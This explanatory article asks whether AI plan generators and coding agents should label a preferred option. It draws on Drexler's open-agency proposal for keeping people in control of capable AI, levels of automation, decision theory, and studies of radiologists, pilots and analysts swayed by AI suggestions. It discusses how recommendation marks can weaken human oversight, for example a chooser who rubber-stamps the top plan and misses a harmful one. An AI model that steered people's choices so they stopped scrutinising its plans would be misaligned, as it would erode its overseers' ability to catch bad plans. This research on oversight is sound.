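# Whether AI plan generators should mark a preferred option

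## The plan generator, the person who chooses and the mark

A plan generator is an AI system that produces several plans for a goal and leaves the choice to a person. That person, the chooser, is responsible for the choice. Some plan generators only list the plans. Others add a mark, which is any signal of which plan the system prefers, such as a "recommended" label, a ranked order or a preselected option. A mark can give the chooser information they lack, but it can also lead them to take the marked plan without properly comparing it with the rest. Whether plan generators should add marks is partly a question of interface design, but it also matters for AI safety, because at least one proposal for keeping people in control of very capable AI depends on people choosing among AI-generated plans.

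### The "(Recommended)" label in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and change software on a user's instructions, often mark a preferred option. Suppose a developer asks one to add a cache (a fast store for copies of data) to the service that counts visits to a website. The agent could use a write-through design, in which the cache sends every change to the main database immediately, or a write-back design, in which the cache collects changes and sends them later. Write-back makes each write faster but adds complexity, and a crash before the changes are sent can lose data.

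OpenAI once used the choice between these two designs as an example question in the planning instructions for Codex, its open-source coding agent. "Write-through (Recommended)" comes first, with a note about simpler consistency and predictable latency. "Write-back" follows, with a note about lower write latency and higher complexity. A last option, "Other", lets the developer type something else. The format follows *Feat*, Rao's January 2026 code change that gave Codex its question tool. *Feat* asks for two or three mutually exclusive options, each with a label of at most five words and one short sentence on the tradeoff. The recommended option goes first and its label ends in "(Recommended)". OpenClaw, another AI agent, has a similar question tool. Its documentation, *ask user*, reserves such questions for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user" but still tells the agent to put its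 recommended option first and label it.

OpenAI's *prompt (#9777)*, a revision of Codex's planning instructions, makes a similar distinction about what the agent may ask, separating facts it can discover from preferences it cannot. If the answer may be in the code, the agent must run at least two targeted searches before asking. If several approaches are reasonable and involve real tradeoffs, it should ask early, unless the user has already said something like "use your best judgement". It then offers two to four options, with a recommended default that fits the user's apparent goals.

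Preference questions exist because the user knows something the agent does not, so it is slightly odd for the agent to recommend an answer. The revision makes this plainer, since OpenAI replaced the cache example with a question about which priority should guide the work. "Ship fast (Recommended)" now appears above "Robust & maintainable" and "Performance-first". Choosing a cache is at least partly a technical matter, but whether to ship fast is up to the developer, and the agent can only infer the answer from the conversation so far.

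Some tools don't label any option as recommended. Google's *Ask User Tool*, the documentation for the question tool in Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent), gives each option a label and a description but has no field for a recommendation. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) presents a version for Java programmers, and its sample menus don't label a recommended option either. These menus may still mark an option in other ways. Google's sample question about which database to use describes PostgreSQL as "powerful" and SQLite only as a library that implements a database engine. PostgreSQL also comes first, and users can't tell whether that order reflects a preference. A strictly neutral menu shows the plans and their consequences with no mark and in an order that carries no information, so leaving off the label is not enough to make a menu neutral.

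### The open agency model

The researcher Eric Drexler argued for having machines write many plans and people choose among them. Much of the older writing on AI risk pictured a unitary agent, a single system that forms its plans internally and carries them out in pursuit of its own goals. Drexler instead proposed an "open agency", which divides this work. People set a goal and limits such as a budget. Generative models, which can produce many different outputs from one prompt, draft a range of plans. Diverse critics help people choose among the drafts, most of which are discarded. Other agents carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks, each with its own schedule and budget, while people continue to oversee and redirect the work.

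Drexler had large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which require many skills over months. He accepted that a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game. He pointed out that people already use AI in the open-agency way for small tasks. A travel planner proposes trips, the traveller picks one, and the software makes the bookings.

In such a design, a human makes the choice partly for safety. Drexler assumed that methods for aligning AI would remain imperfect, and a bad plan does little harm if someone rejects it before anything acts on it. Plans in an open agency have to be written down because other components must follow them, so people can usually read them too. Drexler thought a poorly explained plan was a good candidate for rejection. This protection depends on the chooser reading the plans. A person who approves whatever is at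 the top of the list is still formally in charge, but would not catch a bad plan that the generator favoured.

The choice also carries information about what the person wants, though not very much of it. Picking one of four plans that all seemed equally likely beforehand conveys log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose instead that the chooser takes the marked plan nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining three. The average drops to about 0.63 bits:

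0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(30) ≈ 0.14 + 0.49

If the chooser always takes the marked plan, the choice adds no information to the mark. That need not be a fault, since the agent may have predicted the chooser's wishes well. But a log of accepted recommendations would look the same if the chooser had stopped thinking.

The open agency model neither forbids nor requires a plan generator to mark one of its own proposals "(Recommended)". Drexler gave selection to critics, which suggests that judgments of quality should not come from the system that wrote the plan. But he was describing roles, and he stressed that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them, so one model could draft four plans and then criticise them.

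### Forms of a mark

Marks differ in how much of the choice they take over from the person choosing. A common measure is the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, after studying the remote control of underwater robots. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts on its own and ignores the human. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the condensed version that most people cite. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes within a limited time.

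Sheridan (2014) later reworded level 3 for air traffic controllers in *Automation as alien*, so that the computer prioritises the alternatives at that level. Under the condensed wording, a menu of three plans chosen from many is already at level 3 even with no mark, whereas under Sheridan's the computer reaches level 3 by ranking. The table uses Sheridan's wording for level 3 and lists the forms of mark from weakest to strongest, judged by how much of the selecting the system does. How strongly each form sways people is a separate empirical question.

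| Form of mark | In the cache example | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Write-through stands first because the agent ranks it first | 3 |
| Score | Write-through gets 8 out of 10, write-back 6 | 3 |
| Label | Write-through carries "(Recommended)" | 4, with the alternatives still in view |
| Preselection | Write-through is already ticked, and pressing Enter accepts it | 4 to 5, or 6 with a timer |
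| Single plan | The agent presents a write-through design and asks for approval | 4 to 5 |

Real tools combine these. A Codex question, for example, uses both order and a label. Gemini CLI has no "(Recommended)" field in its menus, but it still arrives at a single plan. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes how the agent asks the user about goals and options, then proposes one strategy for review. A tool can therefore leave the small choices unmarked and still present the large one as a yes-or-no question.

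Whether a mark is a label or a preselection depends on what happens when the chooser does nothing. If a Codex user skips a question, the agent takes the recommended path. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, a later revision, keeps this rule and has the agent record the choice as an assumption in the final plan, where an attentive user can still find it. *Ask questions if underspecified*, a set of instructions for coding agents from the security firm Trail of Bits, allows up to five questions in the first round and suggests letting the user accept every recommendation by typing "defaults". OpenClaw waits fifteen minutes unless told otherwise, and then the agent continues on its best judgment, which presumably usually means the option it had recommended.

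Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the recommendation separate from the choice. Anthropic says the agent asks multiple-choice questions to match decisions to the user's preferences instead of guessing, and a menu that proceeds without an answer undermines that purpose. In July 2026 Anthropic changed the question dialogs so that they no longer continue on their own by default. Users can still turn on a timer of one, five or ten minutes. Ishikawa (2026) explains in *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* that when the timer runs out, the agent takes whichever option the user currently has selected, or none, and does not default to the one labelled "Recommended". If it did, a suggestion at level 4 would become something close to level 6, where the system treats silence as consent.

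Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues point out, and a software project contains many such steps, so a tool has no one level. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a computer which supplies the options really has less power than one which selects among them. If it can filter the options and the human can't find out about them any other way, the filtering may matter more than the selecting. A coding agent that never mentions a third kind of cache rules it out more firmly than it could by marking another option. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experimental study of a control task, treats generating options and selecting the best one as separate functions, each of which a designer can give to the human, the computer or both. A mark affects only the selecting, so removing it doesn't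 reduce the generator's control over what gets onto the list.

### Overreliance, underreliance and private information

Describing how a mark affects the chooser takes four terms, all of which the cache example can illustrate. Independent judgment means assessing the plans without knowing which one the system prefers. The developer exercises it by reading the two cache descriptions with the label hidden and deciding which design suits the visit counter. Private information is what the chooser knows about the case, or about their own aims, that the system lacks. For example, the developer might know that traffic will jump next week and that nobody minds losing a few counts, neither of which appears in the code.

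Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been right. This happens if write-back is the better design for the coming traffic and the developer would have picked it unaided, but picks write-through after seeing "(Recommended)" beside it. Underreliance means rejecting the system when it is right and one's own judgment is wrong. If advertisers instead pay per visit and the agent has found the billing code, write-through is correct. A developer who has forgotten about the billing and picks write-back against the agent's advice would then lose chargeable visits in a crash.

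Both definitions compare the final choice with a judgment that the chooser may never have formed. A developer who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the mark, in which case the mark did no harm. Overreliance is therefore hard to measure, because a researcher has to find out what the chooser thought before seeing the mark, or compare choosers who saw a mark with similar choosers who did not.

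### The disagreement over marks

One argument for marking a preferred option is that the system may know more than the person choosing. A coding agent may have read the whole code base and its documentation, while the developer remembers parts of it. If the agent has good grounds for preferring write-through, hiding the preference withholds relevant information, and the developer can still overrule it. Marks also save time, because someone who answers dozens of small questions a day cannot study each one, and many of them matter little. Marking can also be more candid, since a system's preference may show anyway in the wording or order of the options, and an open label is easy to notice and discount.

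Opponents of the mark argue that the chooser's private information affects the decision only if the chooser uses it, and that the safety value of a human choice depends on the human being willing to say no. People who see a mark tend to choose differently from people who do not, even when the marked option is wrong. Sheridan lists complacency and over-reliance among the problems that research has found when automation removes people from the decision loop. With a mark, a person still formally makes the choice, which may make it harder to notice that they are no longer exercising their own judgment.

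Much of this disagreement is about how often a mark helps or harms, and how serious each kind of mistake is. A mark helps when the system is right and the chooser would otherwise have gone wrong, and it harms when the chooser would have been right but follows the system into a mistake. The frequency and seriousness of these mistakes will vary with the task, so a policy that suits choosing a cache may be a poor one for deciding what a project is meant to achieve.

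## What the system's ranking tells the person who chooses

A ranking is evidence about which plan is best. A chooser who gives it the right weight can expect to choose at least as well with the mark as without it. Decision theorists have proved this, but the proof relies on assumptions about the chooser that real people often don't meet.

### The value of free information

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that if one source of information is just a noisier copy of another, nobody can expect to decide better with the noisier copy, whatever their aims. Hiding the ranking is the extreme case, a copy so noisy that it carries no information about the original.

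I. J. Good gave a simpler argument in 1967, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, condense into the advice to look before you leap if looking is free. Suppose the chooser will see one of several possible marks m and then pick a plan a, and let U(a) be how well the plan turns out by the chooser's own standards. Good's theorem is then:

Σₘ P(m) × maxₐ E[U(a) | m] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is what people can expect if they see the mark and take whichever plan then looks best, and the right side is what they can expect if they choose without it. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who sees the mark can still take the plan they would have taken anyway, and will switch only when the mark makes another plan look better. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state separately will do at least as well as one that must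 impose a single regime on the whole country.

The paper's worked example is a $1 bet on a racehorse, which returns a $1 profit if the horse wins. To put numbers on it, suppose the bettor gives the horse an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the bettor thinks the horse wins 70% of the time when the tipster forecasts a win and 30% when the tipster forecasts a loss. Betting only when the tipster forecasts a win is worth 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 cents, on average. If the horse's chances were 50% after either forecast, the bettor would ignore the tipster and lose nothing. Similarly, a poor ranking does no harm to a chooser who knows how poor it is.

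The theorem assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility and updates by the rules of probability. To update on a mark, the chooser must know roughly how often the system is right in similar cases, and how far its reasons overlap with those the chooser has already considered. The theorem also assumes that using the mark takes no money or time and closes off no opportunities, and that showing it does not change how the plans would turn out. The result holds only in expectation, so a good mark can still mislead in a particular case.

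Philosophers have found exceptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with sixty unlabelled positions, which a quick glance can read only to within one place. Someone who glances at a hand pointing to 53 can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so they would bet on "even" and lose. The same happens at every position, so a person who has to bet on odd or even does better not to look. The case depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, a problem nobody has when reading a "(Recommended)" label.

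A different exception seems closer to real choices between plans. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible rules for how they decide. A developer, for example, may well have no settled view of how much a lost visit count matters. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, defends the theorem and argues that in apparent exceptions, learning has a hidden drawback. Marks could have such a drawback if people read the plans less carefully once they have seen which one the system prefers.

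### A worked example with three plans

Suppose one of three plans is best. The system picks it 70% of the time, and the chooser, working alone, picks it 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

If there is no way to tell when the system or the chooser is more reliable, combining their picks can't beat the 70% that the system scores alone. When they agree, there is only one pick to follow. In 28% of all cases they disagree and the system is right (0.7 × 0.4), and in 18% they disagree and the chooser is right (0.6 × 0.3). If wrong picks fall evenly on the other two plans, in another 6% they disagree and the best plan is the one neither picked. The marked plan is always the most likely to be best, so the chooser does best by following the mark every time.

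The chooser can still use their own opinion to judge how sure to be. When the chooser and the system agree, their shared pick is right 87.5% of the time. When they disagree, the marked plan is right only 54% of the time, and it may be worth asking the system a question or running a test. But the reassurance from agreement depends heavily on the two judging independently. If the system were right whenever the chooser was, and both picked the same wrong plan whenever both were wrong, they would agree in 90% of cases and be right in only two thirds of those.

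Things improve if the chooser knows where their own judgment is good. Say that in a quarter of cases they have private information, know that they have it, and are right 95% of the time. (To average 60% overall, they must then be right about 48% of the time elsewhere.) Using their own judgment in that quarter and following the mark in the rest gives:

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 76%

However, people don't always act on what they know. If this chooser follows the mark instead of their private information in half of the cases where they have any, their score drops three points to about 73%, which is still above the 60% they would get with no mark. Even someone who always took the marked plan would score 70%.

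The conclusion depends on the system choosing better than the person does. The table shows the share of correct choices when the same calculation is done for stronger and weaker systems.

| System alone | No mark | Mark, private information always used | Mark, private information ignored half the time | Mark always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| 70% | 60% | 76% | 73% | 70% |
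| 55% | 60% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% | 56% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 47% | 40% |

The 60% in the third column of the last row assumes that a careful chooser would notice how weak the system is and ignore it. The mark helps a chooser who lapses half the time if the system is right more than 55% of the time, and hurts them if it is right less often. When the system is right 50% of the time, a careful chooser gains about one point from the mark and the less careful one loses about four.

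### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

In the table, choosers lose part of the gain from a good system through lapses, but in an experiment with professional radiologists, errors in using a good system cancelled all of it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper they last revised in November 2025. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some read the same case with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. The researchers checked the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

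The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but, unlike the radiologists, had no access to clinical histories. Even so, it was more accurate than 78% of them. Its AUC was 0.85. (AUC is the probability that a method scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.) A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's report with the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

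The radiologists didn't get that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's and slowed them down by about 4%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical histories, by contrast, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. But the effect of the AI's predictions varied. They improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have the condition, and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

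Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs. The first is that they gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. Their best-fitting model works in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

new log-odds ≈ 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.87 × own log-odds

If the evidence is independent, both weights should be 1. At a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten would have multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing the AI's prediction can't make people do worse if underweighting it is their only error, because they adjust their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough.

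The other error is more harmful. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose one patient in five has a condition, and a suspicious shadow leads a radiologist to put the chance at 60%. The AI responds to the same shadow and gives 40%. If the AI usually gives higher numbers for shadows like this one, its 40% is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the 40% as independent evidence will raise the estimate instead, because 40% is well above the average patient's risk. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

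The researchers grouped the assessments by how this error should affect them. In about 25%, the radiologist would still move in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI's prediction reduced the average error by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about 54%, the radiologist could overshoot, and the prediction increased the average error by 0.033. In the remaining 21% or so, the radiologist would move in the wrong direction, and the prediction increased the average error by 0.043. Weighted by the size of each group, these changes add up to almost zero.

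This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the radiologists didn't update their beliefs as the theorem assumes. But on average they relied on the AI too little, which complicates the usual worry that people will rely on marks too much. Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They leave open whether the same holds for generative AI. The radiology AI gave only probabilities, for one condition at a time, whereas a coding agent can explain why it prefers write-through. A developer can then check whether they had already taken that reason into account.

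### Forecasts and value weights

Unlike a diagnosis, a ranking of plans depends on what someone wants as well as on facts. To rank plans, a system has to forecast the results of each one and weigh how much those results matter. It may forecast very well and still lack information about how much the results matter to that person.

The Codex planning prompt includes a choice between "Ship fast" and "Robust & maintainable." Suppose the fast version takes three weeks with a 20% chance of a serious bug, and the robust version takes five weeks with a 5% chance. If a serious bug is as bad as ten weeks of delay, the fast version takes the equivalent of 5 weeks on average and the robust one 5.5. If a bug is as bad as twenty weeks, the averages are 7 and 6, so the robust version is better. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the ranking changes once a bug is worse than about thirteen weeks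 of delay, and only the developer knows whether it would be that bad for the project.

A "(Recommended)" label on the fast version doesn't show whether the agent rated bugs as unlikely or just assumed that this developer could live with them. A low risk of bugs would be a good reason to follow the label, but the agent would be guessing about the developer's tolerance for bugs, which the developer knows better. If the agent instead reports the dates, the bug risks and the thirteen-week threshold, the developer gets all the information the agent has and can weigh it themselves.

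Doctors' recommendations have the same ambiguity, and several experiments have tested how patients respond to them. In *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers imaginary medical cases in which one treatment was obviously best for their health. The physician in the story recommended that treatment, recommended against it or made no recommendation. When the physician recommended against the best treatment, people were less likely to choose it than when they had no advice. Some people may have assumed that the physician knew something the story left out, which would be a reasonable assumption about a real physician.

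*The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* (Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that this explanation fits less well. It asked 201 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine a torn knee ligament. Surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well for most people with this injury, so the choice should depend on what the patient prefers. Participants read about both treatments and stated a preference, then watched a recorded consultation in which the physician recommended one of the two, chosen at random. Their stated preferences moved towards the recommended treatment, even though the recommendation contained almost no information, since the evidence did not favour either treatment and a recording can't take account of how a particular viewer feels about surgery.

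### How well language models rank their own plans

For the factual part of a ranking, the case for marking a preferred plan depends on how often the marked plan is the best. Researchers can measure this by having a model produce several answers and select one. *KwaiSQL* (2026) describes a model that turns questions into database queries and chooses among its own attempts. With 16 attempts, at least one was correct for 82.83% of questions, and the final answer was correct for 74.67%. When at least one attempt was correct, the model therefore chose a correct one about nine times in ten.

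Selection is harder when good and bad candidates look alike. *FunDM* (2026) reports a test on 100 software tasks. A coding agent had attempted nearly all of them eight times, and every task had both successful and failed attempts. Picking one attempt per task at random would solve about 55 tasks, and always picking a successful one would solve all 100. A language model that read the attempts and predicted which would pass the hidden tests picked a successful one for 74 tasks, a little over 40% of the way from random to perfect selection.

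Models do best when they can check candidates before choosing. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) covers puzzles that come with worked examples, so the system can test each candidate on them. Selection then recovered about 95% of what perfect selection would have achieved. A coding agent that has run both caches against a copy of last month's traffic should therefore be much better able to mark one than an agent that has only thought about them. Training also helps. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to select solutions about as well as one with 8 billion.

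Many plans can't be tried out first, so the system has to predict how well they will work. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested five frontier models, which proposed changes to machine learning systems and predicted how much each change would affect the score. The best predictions, from Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49), while those from two of the other models explained very little. Hardly any of the error came from models being too optimistic about their own ideas. The models were better at predicting whether a change would help than at finding the few changes that would make a big difference, which is a drawback when a system has to mark a single plan.

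*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 AI experiments to test how well models could rank proposed changes before anyone ran them. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between its predictions and the real results by 0.27, and could improve its rankings more than switching to another model. A company might therefore get more accurate recommendations by giving its plan generator the results of past plans than by buying a stronger one.

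### Stated confidence

A chooser with private information also needs to know how much higher the system rates its top plan than the others. Some tools give a score or a probability, but these may not be calibrated. If a system is calibrated, the plans it rates 80% likely to work do work about 80% of the time.

A system can rank options well even when its probabilities are badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. For the 87 problems that stood up to checking, its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved only nine, or about 10%. Solving nine open problems is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were so inflated that a flat 50% for every problem would have been more accurate.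 Its ranking was much better, with an AUC of 0.714. It solved 24% of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 7% of the rest. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician choosing where to start would have done well to follow the model's ranking and ignore its percentages.

Calibration also varies widely between tasks, even for closely related models, so a good record on one kind of choice is weak evidence of calibration on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy when it was spotting AI-generated portraits (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026). On the research questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and about 82% right, while Anthropic's Claude Fable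 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Across these tasks and the geometry problems, overconfidence in the GPT-5.6 Sol family ranged from almost nothing to about 50 percentage points.

Models also differ in how reliable their stated confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, most of them now some way behind the frontier. On a measure that rewards honest probabilities, the two best models did about as well as the one human volunteer, and five did worse than they would have by guessing at random and saying so. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a task on which five of six frontier models were not right more often when they were more confident. A person choosing between answers on that task would have learned nothing from the percentages, or been misled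 by them.

### When systems overtake choosers

The factual case for marking a preferred option gets stronger as systems improve. In the three-plan example, a system that is right 90% of the time raises the chooser's score by about 30 points, and if the chooser ignores private information half the time, that lowers it by less than one point. If the system were right more than 95% of the time even when the chooser has private information, the chooser would score lower by insisting on their own judgment.

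Better forecasts don't reveal what the chooser wants, though a system may get better at learning this too by asking. The chooser can also tell the system what they know before it ranks the plans. If a developer mentions that traffic will jump next week, the agent can combine that with its own information, so the developer doesn't have to. The radiologist experiment gives some support for this, since a formula combined the two sources of information better than most of the radiologists did. But people can't always put what they know into words, and they may not think to mention it.

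Average accuracy is also a poor guide when a few mistakes are far worse than the rest. In Drexler's open agency, people choose partly so that they can reject a dangerous plan that the generator ranks first. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time on ordinary choices, but one time in a thousand its preferred plan would be a disaster as harmful as a thousand ordinary mistakes. A chooser who sees no mark and reads every plan catches half of these disasters and makes ordinary mistakes 40% of the time. If an ordinary mistake counts as 1, the average harm per choice is about 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. If a mark leads the chooser to stop reading and accept the marked plan, the harm rises to about 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. If the chooser follows the mark on ordinary choices but still reads every plan and catches half the disasters, it falls to about 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

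## How a mark changes the way people judge the same plans

A mark does little damage if choosers read the plans as carefully with it as they would without it. One way to test this is to assign the mark at random, so that it carries no information about which option is better, and see whether it still changes what people choose. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommend either rolling out or discontinuing a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the analyst's agent would favour. A coin flip also decided which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and the agent made the best honest case for its side. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent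 86% of the time. If its preference had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Going along with it was not necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view loses little by accepting a capable assistant's suggestion. But the agent's preference also affected analysts who had already taken a side, raising the chance that they would switch by 53 percentage points.

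The trial shows that an agent's preference can determine most of an expert's choices, but it doesn't show how. Other studies, one of them more than thirty years old, suggest that people may search less widely for alternatives, ask for less evidence, feel safer from blame, or accept the system's reasons instead of checking for themselves.

### Narrower search

Storms often force airline crews to change their route in flight. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer aid for this task and four flights with storms ahead. Every pilot could call up the same maps, forecasts and fuel estimates. Ten of them had to draw their own routes, one leg at a time. Another ten could also state how much turbulence and rain they would accept and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.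 The last ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem with the original.

On the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's route was poor. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it sent the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorm cells that might have grown together. Ten pilots were shown this route automatically, and four of them chose it. Three of the ten who could ask for routes also chose it, as did one of the ten who drew their own.

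On another flight, the computer's suggestion prevented a mistake. A line of storms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, and pilots could pass it to the north or south. The storms looked smaller on the southern side, but going south meant flying into a headwind. The computer automatically suggested north, and all ten pilots who saw the suggestion went north. Four of the ten who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind map.

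Recordings of the pilots talking aloud as they worked help explain the results. The clearest example comes from the first flight, on which everyone went north of a storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten who drew their own chose that route, and six stayed farther north. To draw the route, they had to zoom in on the point where they could turn towards the destination or keep going. There they saw that the turn passed close to the forecast storm, and they started to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, checked the time and fuel, and accepted it. Layton and colleagues had made a similar oversight when they designed the case, because they did not foresee that uncertainty about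 the forecast would lead pilots to a more cautious route.

Some pilots accepted the bad route to San Antonio even after considering alternatives. Nine of the ten who were shown that route automatically worked out routes on both sides of the storms in detail, compared with five of the ten who drew their own. Several of the nine planned a western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third, and went back to the computer's route without thinking about how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots treated the suggestion as a default and kept it once they had found a fault in the alternative. A developer could make the same mistake by rejecting a write-back cache because it can lose data in a crash, then accepting the recommended write-through cache without looking for its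 faults.

For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Pilots who drew routes by hand also sometimes produced poor ones. One pilot came up with the bad eastern route unaided, deciding point by point where to fly next. Another flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than necessary.

Each group had only ten pilots, so even if the aids had made no difference, a gap at least as wide as four against one would turn up by chance about three times in ten. The result from the first flight is much firmer. The experiment also tested more than a mark, because the pilots who drew their own routes saw no computer plan, while a plan generator without marks would still supply plans. Layton and colleagues suggested a display closer to an unmarked generator. It would show the best route on each side of a storm, which they hoped would make pilots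 look at the data to choose, but they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. They did not test the idea, so their results don't show whether removing a mark would improve decisions.

### A lower standard of evidence

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people want before they agree to something. Accuracy alone may not reveal this, because someone who says yes more readily will catch more true cases but also accept more false ones. Signal detection theory separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell true cases from false ones. The decision criterion, c, is how much evidence they need before saying yes. Both come from the hit rate H, the share of true cases to which the person says yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false cases to which they say yes:

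d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who says yes to 84% of true cases and 16% of false ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If they start to say yes on weaker evidence, and now do so for 93% of true cases and 31% of false ones, c falls to −0.5, but d′ is still 2 because they can tell the cases apart as well as before.

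*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured both quantities in an online experiment with 290 people. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. The researchers had forensic work in mind, where an analyst must decide whether a suspect matches the evidence. Some participants had no AI help. Others saw recommendations from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers arranged for these recommendations to be right 70% of the time. Another group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties with AI help but saw no recommendation.

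| Help from the AI | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

All three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who saw only a recommendation were the fastest, averaging 28.9 seconds per puzzle, and those who explored the evidence without one were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds. Participants did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Between the two rounds, the people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, further lowered the amount of evidence they needed, while those who saw no recommendation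 did not.

Whether this shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", does harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1 starts with a criterion (c) of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model. They would say yes to about 25% of true themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise these figures to about 37% and 9%. Mistaken acceptances would nearly double, which matters a great deal if each one puts an innocent person under suspicion. In a word puzzle, though, missing a theme is as bad as imagining one, so people with such a high criterion could reasonably lower it.

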